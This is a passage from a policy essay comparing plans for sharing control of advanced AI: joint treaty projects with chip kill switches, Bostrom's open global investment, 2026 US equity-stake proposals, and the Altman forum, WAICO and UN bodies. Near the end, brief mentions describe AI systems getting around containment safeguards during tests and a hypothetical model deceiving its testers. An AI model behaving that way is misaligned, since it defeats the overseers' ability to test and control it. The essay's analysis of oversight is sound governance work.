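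Kill switches would face a similar problem, because soldiers who had occupied a data centre could cut the cable that carried the shutdown signal. It would be safer to design the chips to stop unless they regularly received permission from every founder. But then any one founder, or a hacker with access to that founder's systems, could shut down the whole project. MacAskill accepts that the United States might not tolerate the switches.

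He also suggests a milder alternative, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. If the United States broke the agreement and its partners destroyed their chips, it would still have half of the project's computing power and perhaps the only AGI. Washington might accept losing the other half. According to the podcast Buying Into the Singularity, the AI Futures Project has a related idea, "mutually assured compute destruction", in which American data centres would be located in Mongolia.

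The locks would probably delay a seizure but not prevent one. A delay would be valuable while the United States still needed Dutch machines and Korean memory, since its partners could use the time to cut off supplies. It would matter much less once AI could design and build replacements.

### China and a project under the United Nations

China could join the project, but MacAskill presumes the United States would refuse to accept it as a founder. If China bought the entire 23% and received its share of the 10%, it would have about 24% of the votes. That is less than the third needed to block a major decision, and founders' consent would not help China because it would not be a founder. In return for joining, it could no longer train its own frontier models without the project's permission.

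Chinese leaders would have good reason to see this as the Baruch Plan on worse terms. They would give up their own programme so that a project with an American majority could build superintelligence faster. Rendall and colleagues note that proposals for an international AI monopoly face some of the same obstacles as the old proposals for atomic energy. If China isn't racing to superintelligence now, the launch of this project might prompt it to start.

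The offer to countries in good standing is supposed to prevent that. A share of the profits and a promise of sovereignty could appeal to China, especially if it thought it would lose a race. But China would have no way to enforce the promise after the project had built superintelligence. The offer would be more believable if China had a kill switch or part of the decryption key, though this would make the US government even harder to persuade.

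A UN-led project would be more likely to include China and would have a better claim to represent the world. MacAskill still prefers a smaller group, because he thinks a UN project would be less feasible, would make more concessions to authoritarian countries and could stall in the Security Council, as the Baruch Plan did. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) found no political appetite for an AI agency as elaborate as the IAEA, though creating one would be a much smaller step than building AGI together. The UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact did not mention such an agency.

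If the United States and China trusted each other enough to build superintelligence together, they could probably also agree to delay building it, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes. Rendall and colleagues suggest joint research on AI safety, a less ambitious form of cooperation that they think might succeed even if the larger plans fail. Joint research would not require either country to give up control of its models.

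### A project without the United States or China

Other countries could also build AI without either superpower. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries that have talent and computing power but could not stay at the frontier alone. The group behind the proposal includes the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

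They argue that if these countries rely on American or Chinese AI, its owners can cut off their access, take their data or raise the price. If the countries avoid it, their economies and armed forces may fall behind. A partnership would let them share the cost of training a model, which does not depend on how many people later use it.

The partnership would start far behind. In an October 2025 count of large chip clusters, the G7 countries other than the United States had about 7% as much computing power as the United States. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with at least 100,000 AI chips, for a total of at least half a million. OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, although the European chips would probably be faster than H100s.

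Whether the partnership could afford to compete depends on how fast costs rise. Abecassis and colleagues project that in 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the chip cluster for it will cost $20.6 billion. If costs kept growing at the rate they assume, a run would cost about $38 billion in 2030. MacAskill's figure of $1 trillion by the end of the decade is 26 times higher. A group of rich countries could pay $38 billion without much trouble, but at $1 trillion even the United States might want partners.

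Abecassis and colleagues say the partnership could concentrate on new methods and reliable AI for governments and industry, and doesn't need to match American spending. They point to DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which built models somewhat below the frontier for less money. But Chinese developers have also relied on distillation, which is getting harder, so DeepSeek's example may be hard to repeat.

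They also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That number includes foreigners who now work for American companies. The partnership would have to offer high salaries and enough computing power for interesting work to "call home" many of them.

The blueprint doesn't specify who would direct the models. It recommends letting the project's managers act quickly under the supervision of member states, but it has no voting rule. Members would also have to decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them. Leaving these choices open might help start the partnership, but governments would still have to settle the questions that MacAskill's treaty is meant to answer, such as who can release the weights and what happens if a member takes them.

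The plan would also leave the US government with a good deal of power, because the partnership would need American chips. If the government thought the project was becoming a threat or leaking technology, it could restrict exports to the partnership, as it has done with China. The partners could threaten to retaliate if they included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which supply equipment and memory that American companies need. Retaliation could badly hurt the American AI industry, but it would also hurt the partners' own project.

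A cheaper alternative is "compute-for-access", which a guest on 80,000 Hours recommends for middle-sized countries. These countries would build data centres for American developers in return for access to frontier models. A host country could switch off the machines on its territory, but it would have no say in how the developers trained the models.

A partnership of bridge powers could be useful even if it never caught up with the United States. MacAskill wants America's allies to form a coalition before negotiating with Washington, as the Europeans did before the Intelsat negotiations, and he lists a rival project among the threats they could make. A working partnership would make that threat more believable. If the United States then offered them a place in Intelsat for AGI, they would have to choose between full control of a weaker model and limited influence over the strongest one.

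## Dividing ownership through shares

A country can own part of a leading American AI company by buying shares, without a treaty. Anthropic (2025) named Singapore's state fund GIC, a Canadian teachers' pension fund and the Scottish firm Baillie Gifford among the main investors in a $13 billion funding round. If enough people and governments did the same, no single country would own the most powerful AI.

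But shareholders cannot tell a company's engineers what to build. They can elect, remove and sue its directors, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains. How far shares divide control therefore depends on the votes attached to them and on whether a government will uphold those votes.

### Open global investment

Bostrom (2025) gives the most developed plan of this kind in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. One or more companies would develop AGI and accept investors from around the world. Each company's home government would regulate it and promise not to seize it. Bostrom has in mind AGI that could transform the economy, jobs and national security. He thinks the present system is roughly like this, so his plan is partly an argument against nationalisation. The system has since moved closer to his model. SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026, Anthropic filed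 to do so in October, and OpenAI will probably follow in 2027, according to Parekh.

Bostrom's main example is a single American company, which he calls AGI Corp. Anyone could buy its basic shares, including the governments of rival states, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country. The company could have three classes of shares, with one, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Only citizens of countries that had joined an agreement on responsible AI could buy the two classes with more votes, which would give governments a reason to join. Ideally, charities would also own a good part of the company.

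The US government could still block a dangerous product or halt development until AGI Corp met safety standards. In the full version of the plan, however, it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares.

The US government could help AGI Corp get far ahead by subsidising it, restricting its competitors' access to chips and letting it buy those competitors. It could even require a licence for AGI projects and issue only one. If the government preferred several companies, it would do none of this, and the industry would look much as it does now. Bostrom doesn't choose between one dominant company and several, but he points out that investors could buy shares in all the competitors, so they would not lose everything if one company won.

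### Compared with a Manhattan Project, a CERN and an Intelsat

Bostrom claims only that his model may be better than the realistic alternatives. A national project like the Manhattan Project would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States. It would also need a huge amount of public money and would probably meet resistance from the companies' staff and investors. With open investment, the company and the government could restrain each other, and foreign shareholders would have slightly less reason to race against the project or sabotage it.

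A joint project like CERN would include more countries, and rival powers might find it easier to accept. But governments would have to pay for it and agree on its rules. Bostrom also doubts that a project with staff from all over the world could keep its secrets, or move as fast as a private company.

Intelsat is closest to his model, since its members held shares and expected a profit. His main change is to let in private investors, who would supply the money. Ordinary company law would also be quicker to use than a new treaty. He accepts that governments might see an official partnership as more legitimate than a foreign company. Governments might also negotiate better tax terms in a partnership, whereas the taxes on AGI Corp's profits would go mostly to the United States.

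Buying shares is faster than founding a joint organization like Intelsat, because the companies already exist. But Intelsat's founding agreement required the United States to get some European support for important decisions. Investors who buy shares have no such guaranteed say unless the company sells them enough votes, which Anthropic is not going to do.

### The American proposals of 2026

The proposals in Washington are for ownership by the American public rather than by the world. In April OpenAI suggested a "Public Wealth Fund" to give every citizen a share in AI's growth, and it might donate some of its own stock to start the fund, according to reports in American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that on June 5 Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named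 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. His officials had discussed putting AI shares into a sovereign wealth fund or into "Trump Accounts", which are investment accounts for children, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) cites a July Financial Times report that Altman wanted each leading AI company to give 5% of its equity to public funds.

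The administration already has stakes in more than a dozen companies, including the chipmaker Intel and several mining firms. The control that a stake gives can have little to do with its size. The government took about a tenth of Intel in 2025 but agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. In US Steel, it has a single "golden share" that pays nothing but lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters.

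Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have both the money and the votes that come with owning shares in AI companies. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that his bill would require AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales to make a one-time transfer of half their stock to a sovereign wealth fund. The president would nominate seven commissioners to run the fund, choosing from names supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders told the Senate that the government would have as many board seats as the other owners and could "block decisions that hurt the public", according to the Congressional Record on GovInfo.

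Sanders expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The bill allows the government to spend 5% of the fund's value each year, or $350 billion. Paying each person about $1,000, as Sanders estimates, would use up nearly all of that and leave little for the housing and health care he also wants to pay for. The money is also uncertain, because the fund could not sell its stock and would depend on dividends. It would own only half of each company, so the companies would have to pay their shareholders a total of $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. Sanders acknowledges that many of them don't make a profit.

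American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* objects that government directors with the same goals on every company's board could lead competitors to coordinate. The bill forbids this, but the ban would be hard to enforce. The objection is a good one for most industries, but some coordination might be useful in AI, because in Gan's model a rule that slowed every company would improve safety far more than one cautious company could. The greater danger is that a president who got loyal commissioners confirmed would have a say in every leading AI company at once.

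OpenAI supports a public fund, and Altman says he wants Americans to get more of AI's future gains. He may also want to please Trump or win government contracts (Council on Foreign Relations, *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*). In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making money.

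Anthropic stayed out of the June talks, according to Tech Times, and Amodei wrote that month about using taxes to share the wealth. In October the company created its own fund. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to it, subject to shareholders' approval, and allows the board to add 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. The fund may make large donations or pay money directly to particular groups of people. But Anthropic owns the fund, and the fund's shares have no votes, as Lichtenberg reports, so the public may get some of the money but will have no say over the fund or the company.

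None of the government proposals had become policy by late summer. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) reports that the White House had published no details of its plan as of July and that companies might challenge Sanders's bill as unconstitutional. The bill was still in the Senate Finance Committee in mid-August, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first.

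### What a 5% stake would bring

If Anthropic gave the US government 5% of its equity, the stake would be worth about $48 billion, or $140 for each American, based on the $965 billion at which investors valued the company in May, according to Anthropic (2026). The government could sell the shares to raise that money, but only once.

If the government kept its 5% stake, it would receive no income for now, because Anthropic doesn't plan to pay dividends. Even if the company had paid out its entire cash flow for the first half of 2026, which Mowshowitz puts at $3.9 billion, the government would have received $195 million, or 57 cents a person. To pay every American $1,000 a year from that stake, Anthropic would have to distribute about $6.8 trillion a year, roughly a fifth of what the American economy now produces.

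The votes depend almost entirely on the class of shares:

| Form of the 5% stake | Share of the votes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary shares with one vote each | 5% |
| Anthropic's Class A, which the public can buy | About 2.5% |
| Anthropic's Class N, which its business partners hold | None on most matters |
| Bostrom's 10-vote shares, if everyone else has one-vote shares | 34% |
| Bostrom's 1,000-vote shares, if everyone else has one-vote shares | 98% |

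With ordinary shares, the government could change the result of a vote only if more than 47% of the other votes were on its side. At Anthropic it normally couldn't change any result, because the founders' special share has 50.1% of the votes. (The 2.5% in the table would be slightly higher in practice, since some investors hold non-voting shares.) The seven founders own only about a tenth of the company, judging by Lichtenberg's figures. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote the special share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes, so a public stake would matter most when the founders were divided. Even then, the Long-Term Benefit Trust would choose most of the board.

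A 5% stake would therefore bring only two of the six powers: a share of the profits and, at most, a very small say in directing the models. The company would still build them. The government would pay to use Claude like any other customer, and it would see the company's accounts but not the model weights or the safety tests. A 5% owner also couldn't order a shutdown, since the US government's power to stop a model comes from its laws rather than from shares.

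A stake could even make officials less willing to use that power. If delaying an unsafe model cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, the government would lose $4.8 billion. Abdullahi's *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (2026) raises this conflict between owning AI companies and regulating them. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that the government would have a financial reason to help the companies grow. Taxing their profits creates a milder version of the same conflict, since a tax, unlike a stake, doesn't lose value as soon as a regulator announces an investigation.

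### Whether foreign shareholders could defend themselves

For foreign governments, the main objection to open investment is that the United States could ignore their shares. Singapore's state fund already owned part of Anthropic in June, but the Commerce Department's order against foreign use of two of the company's models still applied to Singaporeans.

The United States could also take the shares. In the First World War it seized the American business of Bayer, a German company, and auctioned it. In 2024 Congress ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American operations or face a ban. Bostrom relies on property rights because they are older and better established than any new AI treaty could be. That is true among friendly countries, but these cases suggest that property rights are weakest for investors from a rival state, the investors he most wants to reassure.

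He lists six ways for other governments to influence an American AGI company. They could vote their shares, regulate the company's products at home, sue it if it neglected a legal duty to benefit the public, put diplomatic pressure on the US government, invoke any relevant treaties or seize data centres on their own territory. Only the votes, and usually the right to sue, come from owning shares. The threat to seize data centres might influence the US government more than either, and any country that hosted them could make it.

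Bostrom also suggests a technical lock, in which data centres would run only while they regularly received signed messages from enough countries. Suppose nine countries hold keys and the data centres need messages from four of them. Any six countries could then stop the data centres by withholding their messages, but five could not, so no single government or hacker could halt the whole project. The United States could still seize the hardware, as it could under MacAskill's plan.

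His most interesting reply is that rich and powerful Americans would own shares too, so they would resist a seizure. Multinational companies use the same method when they take on prominent local families as partners in unstable countries. American shareholders would probably discourage Washington from nationalising the whole company, but they would give much less protection against a seizure aimed only at foreigners. If foreigners owned 40% of AGI Corp and the government cancelled their shares, every American shareholder's claim on the profits would rise by two thirds. American owners might still object, for fear of retaliation against their property abroad.

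The company's AI could make shareholders powerless as well. If the AI obeyed the managers and they ignored a shareholder vote, the shareholders could go to court, but the state could enforce a court order only while it was stronger than the company. If the AI obeyed nobody, shares would be worthless, but so would a government's ownership of a national or joint project.

Bostrom replies that his model is mainly for the period before full superintelligence, after which people may need entirely new forms of government. He also thinks the home government would have to work unusually closely with the company if AI advanced very fast, because regulations take too long to write. He compares the situation to a military campaign, which depends on the judgement of commanders in the field. Shareholders usually vote once a year, so they would have less influence than usual during these critical months.

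More optimistically, he also argues that AI might create so much wealth that even a tiny share, or a gift from one generous owner, would satisfy nearly everyone. He doesn't rely on this argument, and he recognizes that many people also care about their position relative to others and that such a distant promise might not calm a nervous government. A republican would add that people who live on an owner's generosity are still at the owner's mercy.

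Bostrom's best defence is that foreigners would be even worse off with a purely American government project, whereas shares would give them some profit and a few votes. But he admits that this would not currently persuade rivals such as China to give up their own AI programmes. China would be unwise to give up its programme in return for shares that Washington could cancel.

### Wealth instead of citizenship

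Open investment would also give rich people more say than poor people. Bostrom responds by comparing Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If all Americans shared a national project equally and nobody else had a share, the worldwide coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership, so open investment looks slightly more equal.

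The comparison is fair, but it works less well against a joint project. The nine founding countries in MacAskill's plan have about 9% of the world's people. If their citizens shared the project equally, the figure would be about 0.91, no worse than for stocks.

The Gini coefficient also doesn't show who would win a vote. In the United States, the richest 1% own 54% of publicly traded shares. If they owned the same proportion of AGI Corp and voted together, they could outvote everyone else, whereas in a democracy they would have 1% of the votes. Many people own shares through funds, and three fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies. Bostrom compares fund managers to elected representatives. But a politician who upsets a voter loses one vote, whether the voter is rich or poor, while a fund manager has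 far more to lose by upsetting a rich client than a poor one.

The American proposals avoid this problem at home by giving citizens a share regardless of wealth, but they give nothing to anyone else. Bostrom suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for people too poor to invest. At May's valuation, 1% of Anthropic would cost about $9.7 billion. Norway could pay that with around half a percent of its sovereign wealth fund. Kenya, which has about ten times as many people, would need more than a quarter of its government's annual budget, and the founders could still outvote it.

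## International bodies that would write the rules

A country that cannot afford shares in Anthropic might still help write the rules that Anthropic has to follow. Kenya had three chances in 2026. In June it was a guest of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, when leaders discussed Sam Altman's idea for a US-led forum on AI standards. In July it had a seat at the first UN dialogue on governing AI, and later that month it signed the agreement for a Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In all three plans, companies would still build and own their models, but governments would share the rule-making and perhaps some of the power to inspect or stop models.

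### What such a body can compel

A standards body writes rules but usually cannot punish anyone for ignoring them. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards for air travel, but it cannot ground an aircraft. In 2021 the US aviation regulator found that Mexico's safety oversight fell short of those standards and barred Mexican airlines from adding routes to the United States until 2023. The standards had force because the United States, a valuable market for those airlines, insisted on them.

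An inspectorate can also find out whether countries are keeping their promises. The IAEA checks that they aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, but it cannot force its way into a building or close one. In February 1993 it asked to see two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency reported this to the UN Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider. The inspectors' warning came 13 years before North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, but other governments had to decide how to respond to it.

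The treaty also doesn't require the United States, Russia, Britain, France or China to accept inspections, although each has volunteered some sites. An AI agency on the same terms would have no right to inspect the two countries that build nearly all frontier models.

A club can withhold something its members want. In 1989 the G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force to fight money laundering. The task force publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks become warier of doing business there. Pakistan spent four years on one of these lists and passed several laws to get off it. Stronger countries have less to fear. In 2016 the task force found that the United States did not comply with its standard on disclosing who really owns companies, but it did not list the country. An AI club could have even less influence over Washington, because most of the models it would offer as a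 reward are American.

### Three efforts in 2026

| | Altman's forum | WAICO | UN dialogue and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Proposal | Signed agreement | First session and first report in July |
| Members | Unsettled; mainly democracies in the June version | Any state the members approve | All 193 UN members in the dialogue; 40 experts on the panel |
| Votes | Unsettled | Consensus, or two thirds if that fails | No power to pass binding rules |
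| Powers | Set standards and assess risks | Align standards and run joint projects | Discuss policy and report evidence |
| Enforcement | Access to American models | None over developers | None |
| Left out | China, in the June version | The United States and nearly all Western countries, which did not sign | No country |

### Altman's forum, with and without China

OpenAI first compared its ideas to the IAEA three years earlier, in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that any project above a certain level of capability or compute would eventually need to answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how developers release models. They hoped that tracking compute and electricity would make this practical. They also suggested that governments might agree to limit how fast AI's capabilities grow each year,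 a limit similar to the common rule on speed in Gan's model.

Altman made the comparison again at a summit in India early in 2026 and said the body would need to respond quickly to changing circumstances, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In May, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the United States could use its lead to build a global body that might include China, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). The body would set safety benchmarks, share information about risks, and give the two governments a place to talk, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026).

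The G7 summit in Évian, France, produced a narrower version. On June 17 the leaders had lunch with AI executives, and Altman was the first chief executive to speak. Lehane said afterwards that attendees had come together around a forum for "the different democratic countries", according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Amodei told the leaders to cooperate on access to frontier models and trade in chips, and to exclude China, according to an unnamed source cited in PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). PYMNTS compared this to a NATO for AI.

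Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired and which G20 leaders created after the 2008 financial crisis. China belongs to both that board and the IAEA, so Carney's and Altman's comparisons fit the May version better than the Évian one.

In his own account, published in the Financial Times on July 1, Altman proposed a US-led forum of government representatives, independent experts and others, which would make AI "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". The forum would also guard against commercial pressure to race, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). This wording leaves open whether China could join. In September, Altman addressed the UN Security Council, where China has a permanent seat. He asked for common standards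 on testing and human oversight so that countries could compare evidence and check one another's compliance, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026).

The forum looks much weaker than the authority OpenAI described in 2023. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published the same week as Altman's speech, OpenAI calls for compatible national and international standards, common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents. National governments would presumably still have to stop a dangerous model themselves. Lehane (2026) says in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that an American law would give the international effort a strong foundation. That could work as it does in aviation, but only if Congress passes the law.

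Another problem with using access as the reward is that it gives the forum most influence over countries that use frontier models, while the greatest dangers come from countries that build them. Kenya could lose a great deal if the forum cut it off, but no Kenyan company is close to building superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic already refuse to serve customers in China, so withholding their models would not be a new punishment for Chinese developers. An offer of chips might persuade Beijing to accept inspections, but a forum that excluded China from the start would have given up that bargaining power.

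### What the Shanghai agreement says

Twenty-nine countries signed the WAICO agreement on July 16, among them China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Serbia. Eight more signed at the end of the month, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO's headquarters will be in Shanghai.

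Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the agreement article by article. The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI. The organisation is supposed to match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, help members build their skills, encourage open-source development, and bring members' rules and technical standards closer together. Its functions do not include inspecting developers. Magliveras thinks it could still adopt legally binding principles without a new treaty.

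A council of all the members will make the decisions. At least two thirds of them must attend, and they must try to reach consensus before they vote. A decision then needs two thirds of the members present and voting. With 29 members, at least 20 would have to attend, and 14 could carry a decision if all 20 voted. (Magliveras puts the number at 13, but that is just short of two thirds.) If all 29 attended and voted, China would need nine allies to block a decision. The formal voting rules are far more equal than those of MacAskill's joint project, in which the United States would have at least 52% of the votes.

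Countries' influence could be less equal in the early months, because the agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it. Two of those three could then hold a meeting and, if they agreed, take decisions. Countries that ratified later would join an organisation whose first few members had already chosen its procedures and perhaps its senior staff.

Money could also give China more influence than its one vote. Members will pay according to the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency, and the council may take their wealth into account. WAICO can accept gifts from companies and individuals if the council approves and the gifts do not distort WAICO's purposes. A Chinese AI company could therefore help fund the organisation that aligns other countries' standards for the company's products. A member that objected could leave after giving a year's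 notice.

It is still unclear what WAICO will do in practice. Xi Jinping has promised AI training for developing countries, regional cooperation centres and a weather-warning system that uses AI. Veronika Blablová, one of three experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks WAICO mostly relabels help that China already gives to individual countries. Tanner and colleagues report that speakers at a Brookings discussion in July called WAICO more of an optics exercise than a set of clear commitments.

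### The UN dialogue and scientific panel

The UN has the widest membership of the three and the least power. In 2025, its General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Dialogue brought all 193 member states to Geneva on July 6 and 7, alongside companies, academics and campaigners. Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the Panel, whose 40 members come from every region of the world.

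The panel's first report warned that by the time evidence about a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. The panel's chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought advice would make their evidence look political. This may help both Washington and Beijing accept the findings, but it leaves diplomats to work out what to do about them. The dialogue has no mandate to meet after its next session, in New York in May 2027, whereas the panel has a three-year term.

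Magliveras says these UN efforts cannot produce binding rules and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. The adviser the United States sent to Geneva spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. Participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond when someone misuses an open-weight model. One thought the UN might do best by coordinating other institutions without making the rules itself.

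The Security Council is the only part of the UN that can bind every member. In September it held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. But the United States and China can each veto its resolutions, so it could not impose a rule on either of them.

### Objections and replies

Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, supports the executives' offer to work on standards but thinks voluntary ones are only suggestions. In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), he points to the Basel Committee, whose capital rules for banks have force because national regulators impose them. He also wants AI standards to cover how companies treat competitors and customers, including whether smaller firms can get enough computing power. The G7's record supports his doubts. In May it updated its voluntary framework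 for AI companies to report on their risk management, but the leaders did not mention the framework in their texts at Évian.

One reply is that voluntary standards often become law later. Hassabis's industry body, for example, would start with voluntary tests and make them compulsory once they had proved reliable. Starting with voluntary rules is reasonable for tests, which have to change as quickly as the models. It is harder to justify for a duty to admit inspectors, which would change little from one model to the next.

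Others object that the companies would be writing their own rules. In *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, Görgen (2026), a Brazilian government adviser, describes the institutions proposed by Amodei, Hassabis and Altman as "pre-designed by the regulated". He compares the three plans to floors of one building, with Altman's forum as its facade. OpenAI also says in its policy plans that it will develop industry standards "with or without government support". The UN is open to this objection too, because its telecommunications agency launched a commission on AI in July that includes heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic.

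The companies know things that regulators need to learn, so excluding them would produce worse rules. Wheeler would include them but add campaigners and other outsiders, with governments overseeing the process. The Basel banking rules show why that oversight matters. The 2004 version let large banks use their own models to estimate how much capital they needed, and many banks had too little when the financial crisis came. AI companies that designed their own safety tests would be similarly tempted to choose tests they could pass.

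A US-led forum would also leave the United States in charge. Görgen warns that if Washington and its allies design the institutions, they will manage the transition for members and leave everyone else to live with the consequences. Supporters can answer that the United States is already in charge. It has most of the compute and can withdraw a model from foreigners without consulting anyone. A US-led forum could improve on that by requiring Washington to give notice and reasons before cutting off a member. Altman told the Security Council that no country should use the most powerful models to "impose their worldview on everyone else", but he has not explained how his forum would restrain the country leading it.

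WAICO raises the same worry about China. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends free expression, argues in the CEIAS discussion that WAICO doesn't need to replace other institutions to be useful to Beijing. By training officials, setting technical standards and bringing governments together, it could make state control of information seem normal, and its members could then promote that approach at the UN. The voting rules give some protection because China cannot pass anything alone, but they would not stop a government from copying Chinese censorship or from adopting Chinese standards that came with cheap models and free training.

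Blablová thinks WAICO could improve safety by persuading Chinese developers to test their models more carefully. Studies have found that the safeguards of some leading Chinese models are easier to bypass with prompts than those of comparable Western models. More careful testing would make everyone who uses the Chinese models safer, including people in countries that refused to join WAICO.

### What smaller powers want

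America's allies mainly want assurance that they will keep access to the best models. The G7 lunch took place five days after the Commerce Department's order on Anthropic's models. French President Emmanuel Macron urged the United States to share access to frontier AI and warned against nationalist restrictions, according to AI Brief's *Macron and Altman call for G7 AI cooperation* (2026). Europe and Canada were already trying to depend less on American technology, and PYMNTS says the order increased their fear of an American "kill switch". Lehane presented shared standards as a way for countries to keep their access, so the forum would partly be offering them protection against orders like the Commerce Department's.

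Countries outside the G7 share this worry. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals and had 24 members by the end of June. Tanner and colleagues report that many members want reassurance that they will still be able to use frontier models. Some companies abroad are turning to Chinese models, or combining them with American ones. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in late June and signed the WAICO agreement about three weeks later. Joining both seems sensible for a country that cannot be sure which superpower will be the more reliable supplier.

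Poorer countries want help with skills, electricity and data centres. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the UN received before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group that ranked building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for guaranteed access for developing countries. Poorer countries' demand for help partly explains why WAICO, which offers capabilities as well as rules, attracted so many signatures.

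Another group of countries wants stronger enforcement. On September 21, Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which warns about AI systems that get around the safeguards meant to contain them during tests. Twenty countries and the European Union supported exploring an international body that would "set and enforce standards", according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI* (2026). By September 25, the call had the support of 26 countries, which asked for compulsory safety tests and independent audits. Neither the United States nor China had joined, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

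Guaranteed access and strict enforcement can conflict. An international body able to stop a dangerous model might have to cut off a Finnish hospital that relied on it, as the Commerce Department's order cut off Anthropic's foreign customers. The hospital would lose the model either way, but with an international body, Finland would have helped write the rule, and the body could give the hospital some warning and explain its decision.

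### If a company refuses an inspection

Suppose a developer refuses to let inspectors examine a new model that may be deceiving its testers. If the developer were Mistral, Altman's forum could threaten to cut France off from American models, which would give the French government a good reason to make Mistral cooperate. If the developer were OpenAI, the forum could not deprive the United States of its own models. It could publish the refusal and ask members to stop buying from OpenAI, but they would lose the models they had joined the forum to get.

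WAICO has no inspectors to send to Chinese companies. Its council could pass a resolution asking DeepSeek to open its laboratories, and the Chinese government could easily force DeepSeek to comply. If the government chose not to, the council could withhold training or joint projects from China, but China would be providing most of these itself.

The UN panel could describe the refusal in its next report, and diplomats could discuss it in New York in May. An agency modelled on the IAEA could go further by formally declaring that a country had broken its obligations and referring the case to the Security Council, where the United States or China could veto any penalty for its own company. Some proposals for a treaty on superintelligence include a right to inspect suspected sites on credible information, as in If Anyone Builds It's *Article X*, but the effect of that right would also depend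 on how governments responded to a refusal.

The European Union already has a stronger power than any of these bodies. Its AI Act allows the European Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model for evaluation and to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue for refusing. The company might still pay the fine or leave the European market, and the Commission could not stop it from training the model in the United States.

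A US-led forum could fix much of this if each member passed a law requiring its own developers to admit the forum's inspectors. If OpenAI refused, an American judge could order it to comply. The president might still tell officials not to enforce the law, but other members would at least know that the United States had broken its promise.

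## Limits that rival states could impose on each other

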